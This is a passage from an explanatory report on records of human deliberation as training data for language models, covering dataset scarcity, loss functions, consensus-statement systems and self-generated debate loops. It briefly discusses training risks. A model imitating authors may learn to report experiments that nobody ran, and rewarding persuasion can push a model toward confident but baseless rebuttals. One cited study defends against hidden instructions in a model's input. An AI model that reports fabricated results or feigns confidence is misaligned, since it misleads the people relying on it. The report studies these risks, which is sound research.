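| FOMC, 1987–2006 | Economics; English | 7.3 million (est.) | 149 | Up to 19 | Policy votes | Later economic data, for forecasts | Public record |
| Intelligence Squared | General; English | 1.8 million (est.) | 108 | About 5 | Audience votes | None | No licence in the paper |
| DeliData | Logic puzzle; English | 160,000 (est.) | 500 | About 3 | Each member's answer | Logic | Public download |

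Speaker counts can be misleading. *WHoW* (2024), a study of how moderators steer conversations, finds an average of about 4.6 speakers per Intelligence Squared discussion, but the moderator, who takes no side, accounts for more than a third of the discussion.

### Ranking by disputes

| Position | By tokens | By disputes with opposed voices and a resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | StackExchange | StackExchange |
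| 2 | Case law | GitHub threads |
| 3 | GitHub threads | Case law |
| 4 | Hansard | Oral arguments |
| 5 | Congressional hearings | Hansard |
| 6 | ParlaMint | Re² |
| 7 | OpenDebateEvidence | Winning Arguments |
| 8 | Oral arguments | MeetingBank |

OpenDebateEvidence is excluded entirely, because evidence cards have no replies and the release no longer links them to results. The congressional hearings are excluded too, because committees vote elsewhere. Re² then ranks sixth, with about a twentieth as much text as OpenDebateEvidence.

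Oral arguments rise because lawyers argue against each other in nearly every one, while most opinions have no dissent. Free Law Project (2017), the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, reported that its first million minutes of recordings came from nearly 30,000 cases, or about 33 minutes each. The archive had passed 3.2 million minutes when *Oral Argument Transcripts are Now on CourtListener!* (Taube, 2025) announced that OpenAI had helped transcribe it. At the same length per case, that is about 96,000 cases.

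The top positions in the ranking depend on guesses that 1% of threads on StackExchange and GitHub contain a real dispute and that 2% of the court cases have a dissent. If the rate on GitHub were 0.1%, its total would fall to 23,000, slightly below Hansard's. Hansard's figure assumes 250 votes a year in the Commons for a century, and MeetingBank's assumes one contested decision per meeting. The lower positions are more certain because they are mostly based on actual counts.

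### Scarcity in pretraining

The corpora in the table total about 59 billion tokens, even counting overlaps twice. That is 0.16% of the tokens Alibaba used to train Qwen3.

The total stock of human text is much larger. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web pages search engines can find contain 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this is poor or repetitive, so they assume that developers can keep between 10% and 40% after removing duplicates, and can use the same text several times. With both adjustments, their latest estimate, from a June 2024 revision, is around 300 trillion tokens. The 59 billion tokens of deliberation records are 0.02% of that.

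The same revision projected that developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. The largest training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a developer starting from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens in spring 2025 would reach 300 trillion in late 2027. General text may therefore become scarce too, which would make unused records more attractive.

Developers can get more from a small corpus by repeating it, but the model learns less from each pass. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments by Niklas Muennighoff and others in which repetition made up for cutting the text budget by as much as 75%. The formula fitted to those experiments implies that repeating a corpus can at most match the effect of one 3 to 15 times as large. Villalobos and colleagues cap the multiplier at five because reaching 15 would take so many passes that training would be very inefficient. Five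 times 59 billion tokens is 295 billion, less than 1% of Qwen3's total.

Repeating records of deliberation can make them a much larger share of a smaller model's training data. Kandpal and colleagues trained such a model on a trillion tokens and repeated many of their sources six times, partly because they assumed the small sources were high quality. This turned StackExchange's 22.4 billion tokens into 134.6 billion. Court cases, Hansard, StackExchange, GitHub threads and Ubuntu's chat logs made up 12% of their text before repetition and almost 24% afterwards.

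Kandpal and colleagues then trained another model on two trillion tokens, making two passes through the same mixture. Its training data included some sources up to 16 times, and Hansard about 12 times. The model averaged 57.4 on 11 benchmarks, against 54.7 for the first model, so the extra passes did not prevent further improvement. They still think a mixture with less repetition would have done better. None of the benchmarks measures how well a model argues.

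The end of pretraining needs much less text. Kandpal and colleagues finished the smaller run with about 37.5 billion tokens from sources they considered good, including StackExchange but not Hansard, GitHub threads or case law. The records in the table could fill a phase of that size on their own, but it is unclear whether they should, since about a third of the text would be court opinions.

### Fine-tuning and the range of questions

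Fine-tuning often needs only thousands of examples, and several corpora in the table have more. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on Re² in a single pass, using 18,926 papers for reviews and 14,330 for rebuttals. Training on this scale, with four processors, is within the means of a university laboratory.

Developers are likely to run out of new kinds of questions before they run out of examples. All of DeliData's discussions concern one puzzle, the FOMC always discusses the economy and interest rates, and every thread in Re² concerns whether a research paper is good enough. A model meant to help Ruth and Imran decide whether to put in a drain or dig out stumps might learn from Re² to ask for another experiment, and from court opinions to look for a precedent. Neither source would teach it much about how strong the evidence must be before someone spends £900, or when it is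 cheaper to wait for the laboratory's results.

Researchers could test this by fine-tuning one model on 10,000 legal disputes and another on 9,000 legal and 1,000 medical disputes, then comparing them on new medical disputes and on disputes from a field neither had seen. If the second model did better on both, variety would matter more than volume. The experiments on Re² can't settle the question, because the training and test papers come from the same conferences.

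For reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, the developer mainly needs questions with known answers rather than recorded arguments, because the model writes its own arguments. DeliData, DeliChess and the human debates about stories supply 975 discussions with a known answer, but far fewer separate questions. StreetCrowd would add 1,450 games if its data were available.

### Thin fields and missing languages

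Law, machine learning, software and politics in English dominate the table. This has little to do with how much each field writes. Among the openly licensed papers in one of the Common Pile's main sources, Kandpal and colleagues count 2.4 million in medicine, 656,000 in engineering, 462,000 in computer science and 31,000 in law (a paper can belong to several fields). Medicine has about five times as many papers as computer science, but a model trained on them would mostly see doctors' conclusions, without the arguments that led to them.

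Those arguments take place in hospital meetings about individual patients, which must be kept confidential. However, the US Food and Drug Administration publishes transcripts of meetings where outside experts discuss and vote on a drug, and journals such as *eLife* publish their reviews. The FDA transcripts seem especially promising because later studies sometimes show whether a drug was as safe or effective as the experts thought. But they concern whether to approve a treatment rather than whether a particular patient should have it.

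Engineering outside software is similar. Investigators publish long reports on collapsed bridges and crashed aircraft, but companies rarely publish records of the design meetings, which would show whether anyone objected. Public records of business decisions are even scarcer, for the same reasons that companies keep their meetings private.

Language is the other large gap. Of the 16 corpora in the table, only ParlaMint mainly covers languages other than English. Kandpal and colleagues filtered non-English text out of most of their sources, so English dominates partly because of what researchers chose to collect. Smaller collections in other languages, such as the French and Czech court decisions and the 130,697 tokens of student debate in Brazilian Portuguese, each cover a single institution or theme. ParlaMint is European, so it doesn't cover Hindi, Arabic or Swahili. Some of these gaps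 may be cheap to fill, because preparing existing records costs less than staging new discussions. India's parliament, for instance, already publishes its debates.

### What institutions choose to publish

Public records overrepresent some kinds of dispute because agencies make different choices about what to publish. Henderson and colleagues report that the US Justice Department keeps immigration applications from public view to protect privacy, and that Social Security disability applications are closed for the same reason. Decisions on veterans' benefits are public, with the claimants' names removed. Pile of Law contains 840,000 of these decisions, totaling 2.3 billion words, or about 3.1 billion tokens. Veterans' appeals often depend on medical evidence, as disability claims do. A model trained on public records could therefore learn far more about disputed back injuries among former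 soldiers than about the same injuries among warehouse workers.

Records of competitive debate are similarly biased towards the best speakers. According to *Debatrix* (2024), many large university championships publish the motions, teams and winners but no official transcripts, and release official recordings only for rounds close to the final. The *Debatrix* collection starts at the quarter-finals. It would therefore give a model few examples of weak arguments or clumsy replies, which are what beginners most need help with.

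Some institutions also delete records or stop sharing them. Free Law Project created its *Oral Argument Recording Archive* because federal appeals courts were deleting recordings from their websites to save space. StackExchange stopped giving its data to the Internet Archive in July 2024. Users can still request the data for each site, but Kandpal and colleagues found many questions missing from the new files and had to recover them from older copies.

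More text from the same institutions would not correct these biases. Ten times as many court opinions would still omit the disputes that people settled privately, and probably most disputes where one side gave in because the other was right.

### The case that the web already has enough argument

The figures above cover only prepared collections. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages from which most open training sets draw, contains about 130 trillion tokens. If one token in a thousand came from people answering each other's reasons, that would be 130 billion tokens, more than twice the total in the table. That share seems plausible, given that the Internet Argument Corpus contains 390,704 posts from a single debating site. Villalobos and colleagues also cite evidence that carefully filtered web text can train better models than hand-picked sources,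 so a developer may not need institutional records.

This objection is largely right for pretraining. A model trained on billions of forum posts has been exposed to disagreements about almost everything, including medicine, in many languages. Deliberation can be called scarce only if it is defined more strictly than "people arguing".

Web discussions often lose information that later stages of training need. In the Common Pile, each StackExchange thread begins with the answer that the asker accepted, and the others follow in order of votes. An answer may therefore appear before the one it corrects, and a model could learn to trust whatever comes first. The accepted answer is a resolution, but it only records what satisfied the asker, who may not have understood the problem.

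Software tests can supply ground truth for some disputes on StackExchange and GitHub, but hardly any threads there record what each participant believed before reading the others' posts. In the public corpora covered here, few discussions beyond the 975 from the group experiments have both a known answer and a record of participants' views before and after the discussion. Filtering more of the web would add few more, because people seldom write down their opinion before they open a thread.

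## How a transcript becomes a training signal

To turn an OpenReview thread into training data, a developer has to decide what the model will see, what it must produce and how to score the result. The model can learn different things from the same thread depending on these choices, and each set of choices also teaches it something the developer didn't intend.

One objection to the paper about recognising infected trees was that every photograph came from one orchard. The authors responded by testing two more orchards, and a rating rose from 5 to 6. Suppose the reviewer who gave the paper a 4 also asked for a comparison with a much larger program. The authors answered that nobody could run the larger program on a phone, and made no changes in response. The conference accepted the paper.

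| Conversion | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The paper, the thread so far and the next speaker's role | That speaker's next post, word for word |
| Preference pair | The paper and a request for a comment on its experiments | The comment about the orchard, ranked above the one about the larger program |
| Resolution | The paper, with or without its reviews | "Accept" |
| Changed mind | The paper and the objection about the orchard | No fixed text: the model writes a rebuttal, and the rise in the rating is its reward |

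### Imitating each speaker

The thread has at least six posts: three reviews, the rebuttal, the reviewer's answer and the meta-review. Each can be the target of one training example, with the log-likelihood loss

L = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the input, yₜ is token t of the real post, and π is the probability the model gives that token after reading the input and the earlier tokens. Σ sums over all the tokens in the post. Training lowers the loss. If the model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the loss would be 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 2.41.

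As in pretraining, the formula doesn't account for whether the post is right, so the model learns a reviewer's misreading of a table along with the good objections. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work on summaries in which models learned to match their examples, including poor ones, rather than to achieve the real goal.

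Imitating the authors causes a different problem. They had tested the program in two other orchards, so they could write that it works there. A model that imitates their post has tested nothing, so it may learn to report experiments that nobody ran. A developer could reduce the risk by adding the new results to the input, so that the model learns to describe results it has seen.

### Preferring one comment to another

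Developers often train on preference pairs with a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Its loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β × [log(π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) − log(π(b | x) / π₀(b | x))])

- x is the input, a is the preferred comment and b is the other one.
- π(a | x) is the probability that the model gives to the whole of comment a. π₀(a | x) is the probability from a frozen copy of the model, saved before this stage of training.
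- The first logarithm is positive if training has made a more probable, and the second is positive if training has made b more probable.
- β is a positive number that sets how much a given difference between the two logarithms counts.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which serves as the model's estimate of the chance that a is better.

At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the orchard comment 2.7 times as probable and the other comment 2.7 times less probable, the difference between the logarithms becomes about 2. With β at 0.1, σ rises to 0.55 and the loss falls to 0.60.

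The model learns the preferences of whoever supplied the label. In this example the authors supplied it, because the orchard comment was preferred for getting them to do something. Adding two more sets of photographs takes a few days, while answering an objection to the whole approach might take a year, so authors will usually argue against the objection instead. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to raise problems that authors can fix within a week. Labels from area chairs would avoid this bias but would teach the model what area chairs like.

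### Predicting the decision

Let p be the probability that the model gives to acceptance, and let z be 1 if the conference accepted the paper and 0 if it rejected it. The loss is

L = −[z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)]

This is the log-likelihood loss for a one-word answer. If p, the predicted probability of acceptance, is 0.6, the loss is 0.51 for an accepted paper and 0.92 for a rejected one.

The training target is the institution's decision. The NeurIPS experiments showed that a second committee might decide differently on the same paper, so a model can receive a high loss for a reasonable judgment. Over many papers, the model learns to reproduce the conference's decisions, including any consistent prejudice they show against unfashionable topics.

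Developers can also use a resolution as a reward, as in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). It trains a model to write a group's consensus statement correctly even when someone hides instructions in the input to distort it. One of the rewards is 1 if the statement matches the majority position and 0 if it does not. This is a reasonable check on whether the attack succeeded, but the reward is called "factual accuracy", and a majority can be wrong. In the orchard example, a statement in favour of the drain would earn the reward, although the laboratory found honey fungus.

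### Rewarding a changed mind

For reinforcement learning, the developer maximises the expected reward

J = E[R(x, y)]

where y is a rebuttal that the model writes in response to input x, R is the resulting rise in the rating, and E is the average over all the inputs and all the rebuttals the model might write. The loss is −J.

Suppose the model writes a careful rebuttal 70% of the time, which raises the rating by 0.4 points on average, and a very confident one 30% of the time, which raises it by 0.8. The expected reward is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52. Training moves the model towards the confident rebuttal and an expected reward of 0.8, whether or not the model has any basis for its confidence. Using ChangeMyView deltas as the reward would have the same weakness, because a delta shows that a comment was persuasive but not that it was correct.

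The recorded rise from 5 to 6 applies only to the rebuttal the authors posted, and nobody knows how the reviewer would have reacted to a different one. A developer therefore has to ask people to read the new rebuttals or train a second model to predict how reviewers would react. The score changes in the peer-review dataset Re² could help train such a model, although some reviewers will have changed their scores for reasons other than the rebuttal.

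### Results from peer review

Zhang and colleagues used Re² for imitation and for predicting resolutions. They fine-tuned two small general models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested them on 1,000 papers for the review tasks and 500 for the rebuttal task. Llama performed better overall.

| Task | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting acceptance | Correct decisions | 60.2% | 63.2% |
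| Predicting review scores | Average error in points | 1.96 | 1.14 |
| Writing a review | Similarity in meaning to the real review | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Discussing a rebuttal | Similarity in meaning to the real reply | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Discussing a rebuttal | Quality, as scored by a model | 6.94 | 7.35 |

Before fine-tuning, both models accepted every paper, so they were right 60.2% of the time, the share of accepted papers in the test set. Fine-tuning taught Llama to reject some papers, but it made only about 30 more correct decisions out of 1,000. DeepReviewer-14B, a larger model that another team built for peer review, was right 67.9% of the time.

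A model that overrates every paper can improve a lot just by giving lower scores, so the smaller error in predicting scores may be less impressive than it looks. Zhang and colleagues don't compare their models with a program that always predicts the average score. That comparison would show how much of the gain came from reading the paper.

The similarity measures show that the models learned to write like reviewers and raise similar points, but they give a low score to a review that finds a real flaw the human reviewer missed and a high score to one that repeats the reviewer's mistake. The quality scores come from Llama-3.1-8B, the same model that the researchers started from.

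Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RBTACT*, used preference pairs to train a model to write criticism that authors can act on. They collected reviews and rebuttals for 4,825 papers from ICLR 2024. GPT-5 split the reviews into separate criticisms, matched each to the part of the rebuttal that answered it, and sorted the answers into five levels:

1. The authors have already revised the paper.
2. They give a specific plan for revising it.
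3. They make a vague promise.
4. They defend the paper without changing it.
5. They deflect the criticism.

When people checked a sample, GPT-5 had chosen the right level 89% of the time. One criticism ranks above another if the authors did more in response to it. Criticisms are compared only if they concern the same paper and the same aspect of it, such as experiments or writing, which avoids comparing a request to fix a typo with an objection to a proof. This method produced 21,822 pairs, and in 45% of them the authors had revised the paper after one criticism and defended it against the other.

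The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to imitate 13,300 review comments, then trained it on the pairs with the DPO loss. To keep the model from drifting, they added the imitation loss on the preferred comments, with a weight of 0.1. Three experienced reviewers rated comments on 50 ICLR 2025 papers on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Actionability | Specificity | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
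| RBTACT, imitation and pairs | 3.46 | 4.08 | 4.26 |
| RBTACT, imitation only | 3.28 | 4.01 | 4.24 |
| GPT-5-chat | 3.38 | 4.04 | 4.47 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.22 | 3.95 | 4.15 |

Training on the pairs raised actionability, the quality the pairs measured, by 0.18 and helpfulness by only 0.02. Matching GPT-5-chat, a far larger model from 2025, on actionability is still a good result for a small model, though its lead of 0.08 is too small to mean much with 50 papers. When GPT-5-chat itself compared the two models' comments on 105 papers, it chose RBTACT's 57% of the time, a margin that could easily be due to chance.

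Wu, Ma and colleagues report that the gains were not limited to minor problems, which partly answers the worry about easy fixes. They also warn that authors may make strategic promises to get a paper accepted, and that the model can make precise suggestions that nobody could carry out. The study's ratings don't include the original Llama-3.1-8B, so it's unclear from them how much the imitation stage helped.

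### Case law compared with Wikipedia

Experiments with legal text come closer to testing whether the records themselves help. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (Belew, 2025) compared versions of BERT, a 2018 model that learns by filling in missing words. One version was trained for a million extra steps on Wikipedia, and another for the same number on 3.4 million US court decisions.

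Belew then fine-tuned and tested them on two legal tasks. The easier one is to recognise sentences that overrule an earlier decision. In the other, CaseHOLD, the model reads a passage that cites a case and chooses which of five statements describes what the court held. The table gives F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

| Pretraining text | Overruling | CaseHOLD |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, then more Wikipedia | 0.962 | 0.620 |
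| Wikipedia, then case law | 0.970 | 0.681 |
| Case law only | 0.970 | 0.687 |
| Legislation, contracts and court cases | 0.965 | 0.661 |

Case law clearly helped on the harder task. But it differs from Wikipedia both in vocabulary and in how it presents reasons, and vocabulary seems to explain much of the gain. The model in the last row learned partly from statutes and contracts, which contain rules and terms but almost no argument, yet it improved about two thirds as much. Belew also attributes most of the differences between models to how they split legal language into tokens.

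These models have 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion. The training data of current general models probably already includes a lot of case law, so adding more would probably help them less.

### Statements that a divided group would endorse

Bakker and colleagues collected preferences directly from the people who wrote the opinions, instead of inferring those preferences from old records. Participants in the UK, in groups of four or five, each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, drafted statements that the group might agree on, and each participant rated the statements' quality and how much they agreed with them.

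The researchers fine-tuned Chinchilla on the statements that people rated as high quality. They also trained a reward model to predict from a person's written opinion which of two statements that person would prefer. A participant who rated six statements supplied up to 15 such pairs. In use, the system drafts 16 statements, predicts how much each member would agree with each one, and combines the predictions u₁ to uₙ for the group's n members into a single score:

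W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how much weight the least satisfied members get. At 0, W is the average, and as α grows, W approaches the lowest individual prediction. (At exactly 1 the formula breaks down, and the researchers multiply the predictions and take the nth root.) Suppose the orchard keepers consider two statements:

| Statement | Ruth | Tomasz | Imran | W at α = 0 | W at α = 2 |
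|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We should dig the drain now" | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4.33 | 2.25 |
| "We should test a root before spending anything" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The drain scores higher on the average, but the test scores higher in the version that gives Imran more weight. In the experiments, however, changing α did not reliably change how people rated the winning statements.

The version that used the average beat a Chinchilla model that had not been fine-tuned in more than 70% of comparisons. People also preferred its best statement to the best opinion from another group member 65% of the time, although those opinions were not attempts at consensus. When the system silently left out someone's opinion, that person rated their agreement with the result 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale, so the statements reflected the particular group. Data collection cost about £46,000.

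*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) developed this into the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The system predicts how each person would rank the drafts and chooses a winner by ranked-choice voting. Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. Across three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time. The critiques make the exchange more like deliberation, although participants respond only to the machine.

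In 75 groups, the researchers compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, who earned a bonus for writing the preferred one. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training, so the result does not show that the system outperforms professional mediators.

Groups were also less divided after the discussions. The majority's lead over the minority on a question grew by about eight percentage points, but it didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be mediation in general.

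The fine-tuned Chinchilla did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was only prompted. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to the reward model's training on people's preferences for this task. They add that predicting and counting the votes contributed more to the system's success than any other part. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, so current models might do better with a prompt alone.

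Later results have been more mixed. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tested a version of the Habermas Machine that writes its statements with Gemma 2 9B, a small general model. It measured how surprising the statement is from the viewpoint of the group member it suits least, so lower scores are better. The score was 15.54 with one draft and 15.55 with fifty. More drafts help only if the system can tell which one people will like, and this measure does not use people's ratings.

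X, the social network, uses a similar signal on a larger scale. Users propose notes that add context to misleading posts, and X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed rewarding a model for writing notes that different types of users would rate highly. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes a system with an AI writer trained on what people previously found helpful and a separate model that predicts whether a new note will be rated helpful.

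All these systems learn from approval, which, like other human labels, can reflect people's mistakes. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, so if all three orchard keepers had blamed standing water, its statement would have been well written and blamed standing water too. Tessler, Evans and colleagues also expect that seeking approval from a large group could lead to short, bland statements. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews objections to consensus as a goal and notes a recurring argument that people should also be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. This is a reason to keep the opinions and critiques with the final statement in a training corpus.

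### Do the gains carry over to other fields?

Bakker and colleagues set aside 302 questions on topics absent from training. On these, people preferred the model's best statement to the best human opinion 59.5% of the time, compared with 65% on familiar topics. Most of the model's advantage therefore carried over to new topics, but the task was the same and the participants were still people in the UK answering questions about public policy.

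The other experiments tested models on tasks closer to their training data. RBTACT, like Re², used machine-learning papers for both training and testing, and Belew's tasks were all about law. None of them tested whether a model trained on peer reviews or court opinions argues better about anything else.

These studies also don't establish whether deliberation itself helps. Neither Re² nor RBTACT includes a control model trained on the same amount of ordinary text. The Wikipedia comparison has such a control, but the texts differ in subject as well as type. Kim and colleagues' comparison of conversations with monologues better isolates the effect of conversational form, but their conversations were simulated.

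A more informative experiment would train three copies of one model. The first would train on complete peer-review threads. The second would train on the same posts in random order, so that replies no longer followed the objections they answered. The third would train on an equal number of tokens from published papers in the same field. All three would then judge arguments in a different field, such as medicine or town planning. If the first model did no better than the second, keeping the posts in order would have added little, and a developer could use them without reconstructing the threads.

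## Why self-generated debate is circular

The training methods described so far begin with arguments that people wrote or rated. These are slow and expensive to collect, while a language model can write a debate in seconds. A self-generated debate is a transcript in which every speaker is the same model or a very similar one. Developers can replace human debates with these transcripts only if a model can learn enough from its own words.

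### The loop

Suppose a developer tells a model that three apple trees in a wet row died over the winter, with a white growth under the bark, and asks whether water or fungus killed them. The developer can turn this question into training data as follows:

1. Three copies of the model each write an answer with reasons. The answers can differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
2. Each copy reads the other answers and revises its own, for one or more rounds.
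3. The copies vote, and the most common answer becomes the label.
4. The developer trains the model on the transcripts that end in that answer and discards the rest.
5. The trained model replaces the copies, and the loop starts again.

If two of the three copies name the water as the cause, the model learns to give that answer, even though no laboratory result enters the loop.

### The argument in steps

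The program that writes the transcript uses only the question, the model's weights (its parameters) and some random numbers. The random numbers have nothing to do with the trees, so

P(truth | question, weights, transcript) = P(truth | question, weights)

Someone who already knew everything the question and the weights imply would learn nothing about the trees from the transcript. The human debate was different because Imran brought a photograph and Ruth brought a rainfall log, and neither could have worked out the other's evidence by thinking.

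The next step concerns training. Suppose the developer skips the vote and trains the model on everything it writes. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to a text x, and let ∇ be the gradient, which lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes. Training on x moves the weights along ∇ log p(x). The average over all the texts the model might write is

E[∇ log p(x)] = Σ p(x) ∇ log p(x) = Σ p(x) × ∇p(x) / p(x) = Σ ∇p(x) = ∇ Σ p(x) = ∇1 = 0

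The probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose a model with a single weight w answers "fungus" with probability σ(w) = 0.7 and "water" with probability 0.3. Training on "fungus" raises w by an amount proportional to 0.3, and training on "water" lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.7. Averaged over the model's own answers, the change is proportional to 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. A particular batch may contain too many of one answer and change the model a little, but these changes are not biased in either direction.

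A selection rule changes this. If s(x) is 1 for the texts the developer keeps and 0 for the others, the same algebra gives

E[s(x) ∇ log p(x)] = ∇ E[s(x)]

with s held fixed. Training now makes the kept texts more probable, so the rule supplies the direction. Extra computation can supply one too. If the developer trains the model to give at once the answer it reached after a long debate, the training texts no longer follow the probabilities of the model's immediate answers, and the average gradient is usually not zero.

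In this loop, the selection rule is a vote among copies of the model, so its information comes from the same question and weights that produced the transcript. The vote can identify the model's most frequent answer, which helps only where that answer is right.

### A three-way vote

Suppose a model is right with probability p on some question, and three copies vote. All three are right with probability p³ and exactly two with probability 3p²(1 − p), so the majority is right with probability p²(3 − 2p). If training makes the model match the vote, that probability becomes the new p.

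A model might instead be right with probability 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.3 on the rest, for an average accuracy of 0.600. After one turn of the loop, these probabilities become 0.972 and 0.216, and the average falls to 0.594. After another turn they are 0.998 and 0.120, with an average of 0.559. With each turn the model becomes more certain of its usual answers, including the wrong ones, and its average accuracy approaches 0.5.

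| Probability of being right at the start | Average | After 1 turn | After 2 | After 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on half the questions, 0.3 on half | 0.600 | 0.594 | 0.559 | 0.520 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 on every question | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.716 | 0.803 | 1 |
| 0.9 on 70% of questions, 0.3 on 30% | 0.720 | 0.745 | 0.734 | 0.712 | 0.7 |

A model that is right with probability 0.6 on every question also averages 0.600, but the loop makes it perfect. Accuracy converges to the share of questions on which the model's probability of being right starts above 0.5, which can't be determined from the starting average. In the last row, accuracy rises for one turn and then declines, so a developer who stopped after the first turn would report an improvement.

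These figures assume that each question has only two possible answers, the copies vote independently, training matches the vote exactly, and training on one question does not affect another. With more possible answers, a probability of 0.3 for the right answer can be enough. For example, if seven wrong answers have a probability of 0.1 each, a vote among many copies will usually be right.

The harmful case occurs in practice. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers the test questions many times and trains on its own majority answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer is rewarded, becomes more frequent, and then gets a larger majority in the next vote. Wrong majorities also become much more common as questions get harder. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026)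 tracks a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the hard competition problems in AIME25. Its majority answers were almost always wrong. During training, its answers became nearly unanimous and its accuracy fell to zero.

### Wrong votes that cancel out

The assumption that questions don't affect each other is the weakest of the four, because a model uses the same weights for all of them. Wilson, Huang and Huang argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) that these shared weights can make the loop work despite wrong votes. Each training step adds up the gradients from a large batch of questions. In their measurements, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions accounted for the rest. A wrong vote therefore does little damage unless the errors on many questions push the weights in the same direction.

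In the five models tested, the average update with majority votes as labels pointed the same way as the average update with the true answers, within the margin of error. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, and the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

In another test, flipping 20% of the true labels at random left the direction of the update unchanged. Flipping the same share according to response length cut the update's agreement with the true direction to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When 31% were flipped this way, the update pointed slightly the wrong way. Whether the errors follow a pattern matters much more than how many there are.

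A wrong majority can become right during training on votes, unlike in the simple voting example, where it can only get stronger. Wilson and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-4B-Base on votes and tested it on 134 hard problems that it had not trained on. Its majority answer was wrong on 66 of them at the start. After 20 steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation would produce.

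Training on the true answers still produced higher accuracy. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the accuracy of a single answer rose by 23.7 percentage points after training on votes and by 26.2 after training on true answers. The accuracy of a vote among 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on votes, and to 84.5% after training on true answers. Training on votes mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would have reached by voting, while training on true answers also changed the answers it reached by voting.

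The training runs were short and used one model from the Qwen family, whose models can improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness. Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail where errors are shared, as with widespread misconceptions. Questions like the orchard one seem at risk. A model that overestimates how often weather kills plants will make the same mistake on hundreds of gardening questions, and those errors will accumulate.

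### What a model knows but does not say

Another reply is that the transcript contains no new evidence, but that this doesn't matter much. The equation about evidence describes a reader who has already worked out everything the weights imply, and no real model has done that. Similarly, people learn from proofs in geometry even though the axioms already imply all the theorems.

In the orchard question, the model's pretraining data may have included the fact that honey fungus forms white sheets under the bark, but a quick answer might mention only the wet row. A question from another copy about the white growth may lead the first copy to use that fact and change its answer. Training on the new answer can then let the model produce it immediately next time and use its computation on a harder point.

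This reply seems right for mathematics, where the question contains everything needed for the answer. It is less convincing for facts that nobody has told the model. If waterlogging and fungus both fit the description, more debate between the copies can't establish which is the cause without a laboratory test of a root.

### Three experiments

Three research teams have trained models on debates the models generated themselves, without using the correct answers. All three teams tested the trained models mainly on mathematics problems with known answers.

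Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, trained several copies of one model, each on different data. Three copies learned to write first answers, and each learned from its own answers that had matched the final vote. Three others learned to act as critics from transcripts that ended with the winning answer. Some of these transcripts began with a different answer, so that the critics would also learn to correct mistakes. The team trained on 500 problems and tested on another 500.

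On the easier levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, a single answer from the 4-billion-parameter model Phi-3 was right 45.6% of the time. Debate without training reached 53.4%. A group of trained models reached 58.8%, and 66.0% after five rounds of training. With copies of a single model trained on the debates, accuracy stopped improving after one round and then fell, and the answers became much more alike.

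Separate training helped only modestly in the first round, when the specialised groups beat copies of a single trained model by 2 to 5 percentage points on MATH, depending on the model. Each score had a standard error of about 2 points. The larger benefit came later, because the group kept enough variety to go on improving. Variety also makes a vote more reliable, since models that reason differently are less likely to make the same mistake. However, a user has to run six models instead of one.

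Subramaniam and colleagues also report that their method beat one that trains on the true answers, which scored 51.8% with Phi-3. But the comparison appears to have favored their method, because its score came from a group of models that debated, while the other score came from one model answering alone. The result therefore doesn't show that votes are better training labels than true answers.

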